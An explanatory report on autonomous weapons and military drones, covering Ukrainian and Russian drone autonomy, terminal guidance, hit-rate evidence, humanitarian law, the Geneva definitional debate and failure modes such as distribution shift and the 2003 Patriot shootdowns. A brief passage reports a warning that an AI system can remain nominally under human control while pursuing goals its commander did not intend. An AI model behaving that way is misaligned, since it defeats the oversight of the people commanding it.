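# Autonomous weapons and military drones as AI risks, abroad and at home

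## Drones, autonomy and the law of war in brief

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Most weapons that now come close to this description are drones, or uncrewed aircraft. A person may fly a drone remotely, onboard software may fly it, or control may pass between the two mid-flight. The term "autonomous weapon" has no settled meaning, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out. States are still discussing a possible treaty in Geneva, and Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, expected them to meet there again in mid-November 2026.

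An army hunting enemy trucks and a police force watching a crowd can buy drones with much the same airframe, camera and recognition software. They raise different questions because the law gives governments different powers abroad and at home. In a war abroad, soldiers may kill enemy soldiers, so the debate is about whether the weapon hits the right people and who is responsible when it doesn't. At home there is no enemy army to target, so the disputes are about surveillance, arming the police, and who may jam or shoot down other people's drones over airports and stadiums.

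### Three types of drone

A crew on the ground flies a remotely piloted aircraft over a data link, releases a bomb or missile from it, and brings it home. One example is the Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2, which Ukraine used against the Russian columns advancing on Kyiv in 2022. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) also describes heavy Ukrainian bomber drones that carry 20 to 40 kilograms.

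A one-way attack drone carries its warhead into the target. Most small ones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, cheap quadcopters that a pilot steers using live video from an onboard camera. The long-range ones resemble small aeroplanes. Ukrainian planners usually give each of these long-range drones more than 1,000 waypoints to steer it around Russian air defences, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar for CSIS, a Washington think tank.

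A loitering munition circles an area until its operator or its software finds a target, then destroys itself in the attack. Since the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy has been able to detect enemy radars by their emissions and attack them.

In practice, these types of drone overlap. In *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026), an officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov explains that units divide a Russian supply road into sections and send one-way attack drones along it "in hunting mode". A one-way attack drone used this way does the job of a loitering munition.

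### The steps of an attack

"Kill chain" is the military term for the sequence from spotting a target to checking the damage. It has six steps: find, identify, track, select, attack and assess. Software can now do some or all of the work at each step.

Before any of this, the drone has to reach the area. Software can also guide it there, by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images. American Tomahawk cruise missiles already used a version of this method in the 1980s, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN.

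Finding means picking out anything in the video that might matter. Ukraine's defence ministry reports in *Smart weapons* that one of its systems detects 70 per cent of the enemy equipment visible in its video streams, taking 2.2 seconds per item. Identifying means recognising what the object is, such as a tank, a lorry or a civilian car. Tracking means following it while both it and the drone move. Fog, decoys and camouflage can disrupt each of these steps. Russian crews have started painting zebra stripes on their vehicles to confuse the recognition software, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026).

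Selecting is the decision to attack one object rather than another. The earlier steps produce information, whereas this one commits force, and most of the controversy over autonomous weapons is about it. The Ukrainian ministry says a human operator makes the final decision. The Azov officer described the same policy to Altman but acknowledged that the drones can recognise and engage a target without an operator. Human control over selection is therefore a rule that these units follow even though the equipment does not require it.

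Russian forces may already have let drones choose targets without a human in some attacks. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and analysis of the wreckage showed that it had chosen its own target, according to *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), an interview feature in the Ukrainian news outlet LB.ua. Ukrainian intelligence, cited by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, also reports Russian drones and cruise missiles that can search for and pick targets. Both accounts come from the Ukrainian side, and wreckage is usually better evidence of what a drone's software could do than of what it did on a given flight.

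The attack is the final approach, which the next part explains. Assessing means finding out what the strike achieved, often from pictures taken by a second drone. A *New York Times* report from December 2025, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, describes a Bumblebee quadcopter that steered itself into a building after piloted drones had missed it. Another drone filmed the explosion, but nobody could tell whether the strike had hurt any Russian soldiers.

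### Terminal guidance

Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers a weapon through the last part of its flight to the target. In Ukraine it often comes as an add-on. One such add-on, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, consists of a camera and a small computer board and costs about $50 to $100.

The drone's camera delivers a stream of still images. An object detector, a neural network trained on labelled pictures, draws boxes around the objects it recognises in each image and gives each box a label, such as "truck", and a confidence score. A tracker then links the box in one image to the box in the next, so that the drone follows one particular truck instead of jumping to whichever truck scores highest at that instant. A steering program compares the box's position with the drone's heading and turns the drone to close the gap, and the cycle repeats until impact.

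Kostiuk and colleagues distinguish basic systems, which follow a patch of visual contrast and need no trained detector, from advanced systems, which classify objects. With a contrast tracker, the pilot marks a spot and the drone flies to it, whatever is there. A trained detector lets the pilot mark the target less exactly. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Pavlov and Hunder, reporting for Reuters in November 2025, that the software has a memory of motorcycles, cars and so on, and that it adjusts to the car when the pilot sets the marker from two or three kilometres away. The software then does a little of the target selection, though the pilot still starts the attack.

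The farther a drone is from its target at lock-on, the longer it may fly without human control. The Fourth Law's module steers for the final 400 to 500 metres, according to RBC-Ukraine, and a drone travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. CSIS gives an average recognition range of one kilometre in combat and up to two in good conditions. At the same speed, a drone takes 72 seconds to cover two kilometres, long enough for a civilian car to pull up beside the target.

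### Why jamming favours onboard autonomy

A piloted drone usually sends video to its pilot and receives commands by radio. A jammer broadcasts strong noise on the same frequencies so that the receiver can no longer pick out the signal. According to CSIS, Russian units put portable jammers around valuable equipment, each covering a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses contact with the drone just before it arrives. Hills and buildings also block the signal, and Ukrainian jammers frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones. A drone that has locked onto its target from outside the jammer's range no longer needs the radio link.

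Kostiuk and colleagues trace how the two armies' jammers and drones developed. Russia began with jammers on trucks in 2022. By the end of 2023, some jammers weighed between 1 and 30 kilograms, and a single soldier could carry the lightest. In 2024, some drones began trailing a fibre-optic cable, which no jammer can affect but which makes the aircraft heavier and slower. Drones with onboard recognition followed in 2025.

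Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press (2025) that fibre optics had proved far more effective than AI targeting, which often failed on unusual cases. He also expected AI to have minimal effect on the battlefield for Ukraine, a prediction that now looks wrong. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates AI targeting at scale to 2025 for FPV drones and to 2026 for the fixed-wing drones that now attack Russian convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.

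Jamming is only part of the explanation. The Azov officer estimated that electronic warfare made up only about 10 per cent of the effort against drones, with nets, shotguns and interceptor drones making up much of the rest. He also valued the software because it lets a crew launch several drones at once. But if an army requires a person to confirm the target in the last seconds of flight, and the enemy can cut the link in those seconds, the army loses the drone. This puts pressure on the army to move the human decision earlier in the flight or remove it altogether.

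### What the hit rates show

The most useful comparison comes from Bondar at CSIS, who reports that drone strikes succeeded about 10 to 20 per cent of the time without autonomous navigation and about 70 to 80 per cent with it. The figures come from interviews with several Ukrainian military organisations and companies, which agreed on them. They were not measured in a controlled trial, and some of those companies sell the equipment.

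Two details make the gain look less certain. The first number depends heavily on the pilot's skill. Front-line operators told CSIS that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent by hand, so for them the improvement may be less than double. An unnamed Ukrainian official gave Reuters the same range for most units in 2024, and as little as 10 per cent for new pilots, The Christian Science Monitor reported. The second number depends on what counts as a hit. Ukrainian forces accept an impact within a "reasonable radius", which will probably disable a tank but may miss the weak point where a hit would destroy it.

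Other figures are weaker evidence. The "over 70%" for the Bumblebee comes from a sales pamphlet (DroneXL, 2026). The Fourth Law's module hit on all of its first ten launches, which is encouraging but a small sample. In March 2025 developers were claiming 80 per cent, while the commander of a National Guard drone unit reported mixed results in the field, according to Euromaidan Press (2025), summarising a *Forbes* article.

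By September 2026 there was at last a common test, described in the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Seven manufacturers each had up to three attempts to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven hit at least twice and passed. A module with a true hit rate of 75 per cent would pass such a test about 84 per cent of the time, so the result fits the CSIS range, but there were too few flights to establish it. The ministry also mentions neither jamming nor decoys and gives no score for unguided drones. It reports that successful AI-guided strikes have risen tenfold since January, but this measures how widely units use the equipment more than how well it works.

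All these numbers count arrivals at the chosen target. None of them records how often the target was the right one.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

That second matter belongs to humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its rules come up often with autonomous weapons. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets them out. The United States has never ratified the protocol but accepts versions of all three rules in its law-of-war doctrine.

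Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian property. A drone crew may strike a tank on a road but must spare the commuter bus behind it. Recognition software helps tell the two apart. It helps less with minivans, which at least one Ukrainian targeting kit can label, because a minivan has the same shape whether it carries soldiers or children.

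Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A commander could not, for example, blow up a single army lorry outside a crowded clinic if the blast would probably kill dozens of patients. Judging proportionality means comparing two unlike things, and the lorry's military value depends on a wider battle that the drone's camera does not show.

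Precautions in attack are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians: checking the target, choosing the weapon and timing carefully, giving a warning when circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if the facts change. For example, a commander attacking an ammunition store beside a market should wait until night, when the market is empty, if waiting is feasible. The duty to call off an attack is hard to meet once a drone has lost its link, because the operator may see on another drone's video that a civilian car has pulled up but be unable to stop the strike.

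### Armed conflict and policing

In armed conflict, combatants are lawful targets because of their status. A soldier may attack an enemy soldier who is asleep, eating or driving a lorry far behind the front, without first trying to capture them. This permission ends when the enemy surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting.

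Policing, unlike war, starts from a presumption against killing. The United Nations' 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms allow officers to kill intentionally only when strictly unavoidable to protect life, and generally allow them to use firearms only against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. A person's past acts or membership in a group are not enough to justify killing them, so officers must try to arrest a murder suspect who is asleep.

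The situation, not the uniform, determines which rule applies, so soldiers sent to help the police in peacetime must follow the policing rule. Software would then have to recognise an imminent threat rather than a target's status. Detecting a tank bears directly on status, but an imminent threat has no such fixed appearance. A man holding a knife may be about to stab someone, or he may be putting it down because an officer told him to.

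## Which weapons count as autonomous

Humanitarian law covers every weapon, so a definition of autonomy is needed only when a government or a treaty adds rules specifically for autonomous weapons. Four definitions come up most often: the Pentagon's, the Red Cross's, the one that a United Nations expert group adopted in September 2026, and a far narrower one from China. Under all four, an autonomous weapon attacks without anyone approving the particular target after activation. The disputes are about whether the weapon must be able to kill, how closely a person has to specify the target beforehand, and whether a weapon that could choose its own targets still counts if its users never use that capability.

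### The Pentagon's three classes

The US Department of Defense sets American policy on autonomous weapons in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has activated it, with no "further intervention by an operator." An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can do the same, but its operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. It still counts as autonomous because the operator does not choose the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

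A semi-autonomous weapon may itself find, identify and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to the target. Ukraine's terminal guidance modules are therefore semi-autonomous as long as the pilot chooses the target.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous under the Directive depends on the meaning of "specific target group". The Directive's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class such as "tanks" does not qualify, nor does a single model of tank.

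Some homing missiles switch on their seeker only after launch, when the crew can no longer see what it detects. DoD still counts them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the selected targets. For example, a crew might fire at a lone ship in open water but hold fire when a ferry is nearby.

The Directive covers non-lethal force too, so a microwave weapon that picks out drones and burns out their electronics can count as autonomous. The Directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions, cyber weapons or munitions that an operator guides manually.

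### The Red Cross and the Geneva expert group

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A person activates the weapon, which then strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a "target profile", a general description such as the shape and heat of a tank. The user does not choose the specific target and may not know exactly when or where the strike will happen. An anti-vehicle mine arguably fits this definition, with a certain weight on the ground as its target profile.

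The expert group meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). By December 2025 its draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told a meeting the following week that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcripts). AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries were involved.

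Diplomats call the result a "working characterization". It sets out which weapons the talks cover but does not ban any. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross called the July draft of this characterization "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it.

Two sentences in the paragraph settle most cases. Delegates argued over them on 31 August, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The first keeps a weapon within the definition even if a person has programmed in a set of potential targets. The second excludes a weapon when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or specific group of targets. For example, a weapon ordered to attack any tank in a valley is still within the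 definition, but it is excluded if the order is to attack the tank beside the bridge.

Hours before the adoption, the chair read his understanding of the paragraph into the record. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole text, so a system's design purpose and primary function are irrelevant. He added that a formation the planners themselves have identified counts as a specific group, but a class of objects from which the system chooses does not. On this reading, the Geneva text treats target groups in nearly the same way as Pentagon policy.

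### China's narrow definition

In a 2018 paper for the expert group, China listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon. It carries enough explosive or other means to kill. No human intervenes in or controls its task at any point. Nobody can stop it once it has started. It kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets. It learns from its surroundings, so its abilities grow beyond what people expected.

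Few armies would want a weapon that they cannot recall and that attacks anyone, and humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate weapons. A ban using this definition would therefore require China to give up almost nothing. China could still build drones that hunt for tanks by themselves, as long as someone could call them off.

China was still trying to narrow the Geneva text on 31 August 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate wanted the definition to cover weapons designed to kill people and capable of doing so. He also proposed deleting the sentence on programmed target sets because he feared it might include ordinary missiles. But China joined the consensus four days later, accepting a much broader definition than its own, at least as a basis for discussion.

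### Why "lethal" is disputed

The word "lethal" is in the expert group's title and mandate. In 2025, most states wanted to remove it, but a few insisted on keeping it, including China, Israel, Russia and the United States, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter from the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, also lists India, Japan, South Korea and Ukraine among the states that defended the word.

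In the August debate, Russia proposed adding to the definition that the attack must cause death to a person. It argued that without this condition the definition would also cover attacks that only damage infrastructure, which in its view exceeds the group's mandate. The United States and India preferred the wording "with lethal force".

Opponents answer that death is an effect of a particular strike, not a fixed property of the weapon. A drone that hits a lorry kills the driver if he is inside and nobody if he has walked away, and its software may work identically in both cases. In the afternoon session, recorded in another United Nations transcript, Panama's delegate objected that humanitarian law protects civilians from injury as well as death, and also protects their property.

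According to Bruun and colleagues, the compromise grew out of an ICRC suggestion. It keeps "lethal" in the name but adds that a weapon is not excluded merely because a given use injures people or damages objects without killing anyone. This addition removes most of the word's practical effect. The American position in Geneva was narrower than American policy at home, since the Directive has no such condition. The difference may be because the United States can rewrite the Directive at any time but could not do this with a treaty.

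### Why AI is not a condition

Neither the Pentagon's nor the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon requires AI, and Chile's delegate stressed on 31 August that the Geneva text doesn't either. This is because a machine can also select targets using a simple sensor and a fixed rule. A weapon may also use AI only for tasks other than targeting. For example, a drone can use a neural network to navigate over a forest and then wait for a pilot to choose what to hit.

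China's requirement that the weapon learn and evolve is close to requiring that it use AI. China's delegate also argued, in the United Nations transcript, that "emerging technologies" should not include weapons that have existed for a long time. Russia, speaking after the adoption, likewise described the subject as weapon systems that use AI. Limiting the definition to weapons that use AI would reassure states that own decades-old homing missiles and air-defence guns, but it would also let a manufacturer avoid the rules by writing the targeting program by hand.

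States also disagreed over the word "identify". Bruun and colleagues report that India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that can identify, select and engage targets, because they feared it would otherwise include guided missiles. Most other states replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it. South Africa went further in August and proposed "positively identify", hoping to make accountability clearer. But that wording might have excluded crude weapons that fire at anything warm, because they do not positively identify their targets.

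### Seven weapons and four definitions

No official body has ruled on all of the weapons below. The table applies the wording of each definition to what the weapons' makers, users and outside observers have reported.

| Weapon | Pentagon | Red Cross and expert group | China (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Autonomous | Inside | Outside |
| Ship-defence gun in automatic mode | Operator-supervised autonomous | Inside | Outside |
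| Switchblade 600 (earlier versions) | Semi-autonomous | Outside | Outside |
| Altius 600 and 700 | Semi-autonomous as reportedly used | Unclear | Outside |
| Operation Spiderweb drones | Semi-autonomous | Probably outside | Outside |
| V2U | Autonomous, if Ukrainian intelligence is right | Inside, on the same condition | Probably outside |
| Kargu-2 | Disputed | Disputed | Outside |

Harpy's operators choose enemy radars as the class of target, and the weapon selects which radar to attack. Just Security therefore calls this decades-old drone arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

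Ship-defence guns are older still. The American Phalanx, in service since 1980, combines a radar with a 20-millimetre gun. In automatic mode, it detects an incoming missile, assesses whether it threatens the ship and opens fire. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers its last 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, too little time for a sailor to approve each shot. The gun is operator-supervised because the sailor can switch it off. The Directive exempts such weapons from its special senior review when they defend a crewed ship against missiles and other objects. Russia's proposal to make a human death a condition of the Geneva definition would probably have excluded them.

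The Switchblade 600, a loitering munition made by the American company AeroVironment, is an easier case. In earlier versions, a person flew the drone for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive, according to Just Security. The software could keep chasing a target after the link failed, but the operator had already selected that target.

Anduril, another American company, makes the Altius 600 and 700. They can recognise and track targets, coordinate with one another in a swarm and carry out the whole mission cycle. Anduril advertises an operator "on the loop", meaning a supervisor who can intervene, which would put the Altius in the Pentagon's operator-supervised class. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that in actual use the operator makes the final decision to attack or abort, which would put it in a different class.

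In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopters. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens. Each drone could then correct its course without a radio link and use its onboard camera to identify and prioritise targets. The Directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to do all of this within a group that a person has selected. For the expert group, the drones' classification depends on whether the operators marked particular parked aircraft or only specified the kind of aircraft to look for.

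Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition, in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence describes it as autonomous, and it can reportedly perceive, select and attack targets where jamming has cut off radio control. If so, it clearly counts as an autonomous weapon under every definition except China's. As with the Molniya drone in Zaporizhzhia, though, the evidence comes from the Ukrainian side and concerns the weapon's capability more than its use.

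The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, became famous through one paragraph in a March 2021 report on Libya by a UN panel of experts. The panel wrote that retreating forces had been "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2. It added that these systems did not require a data link between the operator and the munition, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

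This wording is weaker evidence of autonomy than it seems. "Remotely engaged" suggests that a person was involved. The missing data link doesn't prove autonomy either, since terminal guidance works without one. Only the word "find" clearly implies that the drone searched for its own target, and the passage doesn't describe a particular strike in which one did so. According to Just Security, STM rejects the autonomous label and says a human operator is meant to carry out the whole of a precision strike. That answer matters under the Directive, whose semi-autonomous class depends on intended use, but it doesn't settle the question in Geneva, where the chair set intended purpose aside.

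### When the selected formation scatters

Just Security poses a case that tests the idea of a specific target group. Reconnaissance spots a formation of enemy tanks. Twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones against it, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. The drones then search the area for individual tanks. Are these tanks still the targets that the operator selected?

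One could argue that the tanks are still the targets the operator selected, even after driving into a wood. If a reconnaissance drone has followed every tank since the formation broke up and passes their positions to the swarm, the drones are attacking the vehicles the operator chose, so the weapon is still semi-autonomous.

Without such tracking, the argument fails in most places. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the formation could by then be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. Suppose the formation had ten tanks and thirty from other units are in the same circle. The drone's detector recognises tanks but cannot tell which ones were in the formation. If each tank is equally likely to be found first, a drone that attacks the first one it recognises has about a one-in-four chance of hitting one from the formation. The selected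 group has become a class of target within an area, which the Directive does not accept as a specific group.

In a desert with no other tanks, every tank the swarm found would belong to the formation, and the Directive's reasoning about homing missiles would support calling the swarm semi-autonomous. The classification therefore depends partly on the surroundings, which the operator may know little about by the time the drones arrive. The drones might also find abandoned tanks, or tanks whose crews are trying to surrender.

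DoD requires a weapon to break off its attack or ask for further input if it cannot complete the attack within the time, area and other limits its operators intended. If jamming has cut the link, the swarm cannot ask, so it should break off. But a commander who had set a wide search area and a long time limit could say that the swarm was still within those limits.

The Geneva text has the same weakness, since the chair's example of a specific group was a particular formation. The Red Cross wanted "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to determine each tank and not just the group. Brazil proposed that the people behind the attack must also determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement", because a munition may loiter for hours or days while the situation below changes. The United Nations transcript shows that Ireland supported Brazil in the afternoon session, arguing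 that the operator's assessment gets worse the longer and farther the weapon operates. Under Brazil's wording, the swarm in the scattered tanks example would clearly count as autonomous, because the operator approved an attack on a formation and the swarm is now hunting single vehicles. The chair kept "specific group of targets" in the final explanation.

### Capability or permitted use

The Directive defines autonomous weapons by what they *can* do, but semi-autonomous weapons by what they are *intended* to do. A drone that can choose its own targets but whose crew always chooses them meets both definitions. The Pentagon's procedures resolve this overlap by intention. A weapon avoids the senior review as semi-autonomous only if it has no mode intended for autonomous use. Using the Altius as an example, Just Security similarly concludes that a weapon's class depends on both its technical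 capacity and the military's decision to let it act alone.

In Geneva, India preferred a test based on what a weapon was "designed to" do, though its delegate said this was not a red line. Switzerland objected that this would shift attention from what a system can do to its makers' stated purpose. The objection is strong, because a commander can change a permission with one order, and other governments will probably not find out until the drones have attacked. The Azov unit, for example, keeps an operator in charge of drones that do not need one, so it may only have to change that policy for them to operate without one.

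A capability test has problems too. It could cover a large share of the drones now flying in Ukraine, including many whose pilots approve every strike. Capability is also hard to check from outside, because a software update can add it overnight. But covering too many weapons does less harm than it might seem to, because a weapon that meets the definition is not necessarily illegal, as France, Chile and Pakistan all pointed out in the August debate. Meeting the definition only means that rules on testing or human control might apply. Such rules are reasonable for a drone that could choose its own targets, even if nobody has yet allowed it to.

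The Geneva text does not apply the capability test consistently. Its second sentence excludes a system when the people behind an attack determine the specific target, so a system's status can change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the same Altius would be outside the definition when its operator picks a lorry and inside it when the operator lets it choose the target. The chair's insistence on capability suggests that it should be inside in both cases. States will have to settle this if they ever turn the working text into a treaty.

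### Software that recommends targets

Suppose a program analyzes drone video, satellite pictures and intercepted calls and gives an officer a list of fifty buildings, ranked by how likely each is to contain a command post. The officer picks the third, and an aircraft bombs it. This attack involves no autonomous weapon under any of the four definitions, because the program cannot fire anything and the officer chose the target. If the program is separate from the weapon, the DoD Directive does not apply to it, because the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. If the same function were built into the weapon, it would be one of the functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may perform.

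Yet the program has done much of the selecting. The Directive defines target selection as identifying a target or a specific group of targets "for engagement", which fairly describes what the list does. The officer can reject any of the fifty buildings but is unlikely to consider one that the program missed. If the program has misclassified a school as a headquarters, the school appears on the list as a ranked suggestion, and catching the error depends on how well the officer checks.

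According to Just Security, AI already automates or advises on steps before and after weapons fire in the war in Iran. The American company Scale AI promotes what it calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents would plan and test courses of action for commanders and carry out some steps themselves. It is unclear where such agents would fit in the Pentagon's classes. INHR, an organisation that runs expert dialogues on military AI, warned the Geneva meeting that a system can remain nominally under human control while pursuing a goal in ways its commander did not intend.

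The Geneva definition could cover the program if an army removed the officer and sent the list straight to the drones. The program and the drones together would then be a lethal autonomous weapon system, even though the program's code had not changed. Russia and France both wanted the definition to cover systems whose parts are in different places, such as a computer that selects targets and a separate drone that attacks them.

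## How autonomous weapons can cause unintended harm

An autonomous weapon can kill the wrong people even when no part has broken down. Its software may mistake a civilian car for a military one, or an enemy may trick it into doing so. Opposing weapons may react to each other in ways that neither army has tested, and a small clash may grow before any leader hears of it. Armed groups may also copy the technology. Mistaken identity is the best documented of these dangers. Researchers have measured it in experiments, and it has killed friendly pilots in war. There is less evidence for the other dangers, and some are supported only by argument.

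### Conditions unlike the training data

A recognition network uses whatever cues separate the categories in its training pictures. Some are real features of a tank, such as its gun barrel, but others are coincidences in how the pictures were collected. If most of the tank pictures come from muddy training grounds, the network may treat mud as evidence of a tank. In snow or fog, the useful cues may disappear, or the misleading ones may turn up on a tractor. Researchers call this mismatch between training and field conditions domain shift or distribution shift. The network's confidence score doesn't necessarily fall when it happens, so the drone's software may give no warning.

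In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) measured how camouflage affects a detector. They trained it on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle, then tested it on seven of those types, using 190 photographs without camouflage and 303 with it. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on both identifying the vehicle correctly and locating it accurately in the image. The score was 86.6 without camouflage and 56.8 with it. Foliage lowered the score most, to 54.1. Multi-spectral camouflage, which changes a vehicle's surface but mostly leaves its outline intact, lowered it only to 75.4.

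The vehicles in these photographs were mostly still easy to see, but the detector mainly had trouble telling similar types apart. The seven types included the Russian T-90, German Leopard 2 and American M1A2 tanks. A drone that confused these tanks could attack a friendly crew.

Stein and colleagues also used an image-editing model to add artificial camouflage to some of the training pictures. This raised the score to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss, without making the detector worse on uncamouflaged vehicles. An army can therefore prepare its software for conditions it expects, but not for ones it hasn't thought of. The team tested only one detector, on close-ups taken from the ground, so the numbers would differ for a drone. The test also doesn't measure how often a detector mistakes a civilian lorry for a target, because it was about military vehicles.

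*Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) provides six sets of simulated aerial images, each with different weather, so that researchers can train a detector in one kind of weather and test it in another. A drone could also carry software that detects when its images no longer resemble the training data, and break off its attack when that happens. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compares three open-source tools for detecting such shifts and finds a trade-off between how well a method detects a shift and how quickly it responds. Speed matters because a drone may be only 18 seconds from its target when it locks on.

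A weapon can also recognise its target correctly and still kill bystanders. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) reports that the Russian Molniya drone in Zaporizhzhia was heading for propane tanks, which its software had been trained to identify. It missed them and hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians, as *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (Tu.no, 2026) also reports. If these accounts are right, the recognition software worked. The people who sent an armed drone to a petrol station are more to blame for the deaths than any fault in that software.

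### The base-rate problem

Even a very accurate recogniser raises many false alarms when most of the objects it scans are civilian. Suppose a recogniser catches 99 per cent of military objects and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. If it scans 10,000 objects around a town, of which 50 are military, it will flag on average 49.5 of the military objects and 99.5 of the 9,950 civilian ones. Only a third of the flagged objects are military, so a drone that attacked everything it flagged would hit about two civilian objects for every military one.

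The share of alarms that are correct depends on the surroundings. On a road near the front where half of the 10,000 objects were military, the same recogniser would flag 4,950 military objects and 50 civilian ones, so 99 per cent of its alarms would be correct. A good score on a test range full of tanks is therefore a poor guide to how the weapon would perform in a city.

A second check can remove nearly all the false alarms, but it helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a heat sensor with the same error rates as the camera examines each of the 149 flagged objects. If its mistakes are unrelated to the camera's, it passes 49 of the military objects and only one of the others. But if half of the camera's false alarms are tractors with warm engines, and the heat sensor mistakes every one of them for an armoured vehicle, about 50 false alarms get through.

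A human check works the same way. The table assumes that a careful reviewer rejects 90 per cent of the false alarms and 5 per cent of the real targets, while a hurried reviewer approves every real target but rejects only 20 per cent of the false alarms.

| Check on the flagged objects | Military objects left | Other objects left | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 99.5 | 33% |
| Second sensor with independent errors | 49 | 1 | 98% |
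| Second sensor that makes half of the same errors | 49 | 50 | 49% |
| Careful reviewer | 47 | 10 | 83% |
| Hurried reviewer | 49.5 | 80 | 38% |

Errors are often correlated in practice. Two cameras in the same fog both lose the outline of a vehicle. A reviewer who sees only the drone's blurred picture, with the object already boxed and labelled "tank", has little basis for disagreeing. To catch more mistakes, the reviewer needs information that the recogniser didn't have, such as a report from a soldier nearby, and enough time to use it.

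### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The base-rate problem arose in practice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The American Patriot air-defence system tracks objects by radar, and its computer classifies them as aircraft or various kinds of missile. On 22 March, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that the computer had classified as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Both men on board died. In April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the computer had classified as a ballistic missile.

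US Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in the Iraq campaign, or about one for every 20,000 coalition flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 of these flights and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot units fired on only 11 targets in all, so 18 per cent of their targets were friendly, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. The board concluded that with 60 Patriot units watching so many flights, even a failure with a very low probability could lead to a shootdown.

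The inquiries into the Tornado disagreed about how far a single fault was to blame. US Central Command attributed the mistake to the aircraft's transponder, which should have answered the Patriot's electronic "friend or foe" signal, and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) also found that the transponder had failed, most likely from a loss of power that the aircrew could not see, but listed seven other contributory factors.

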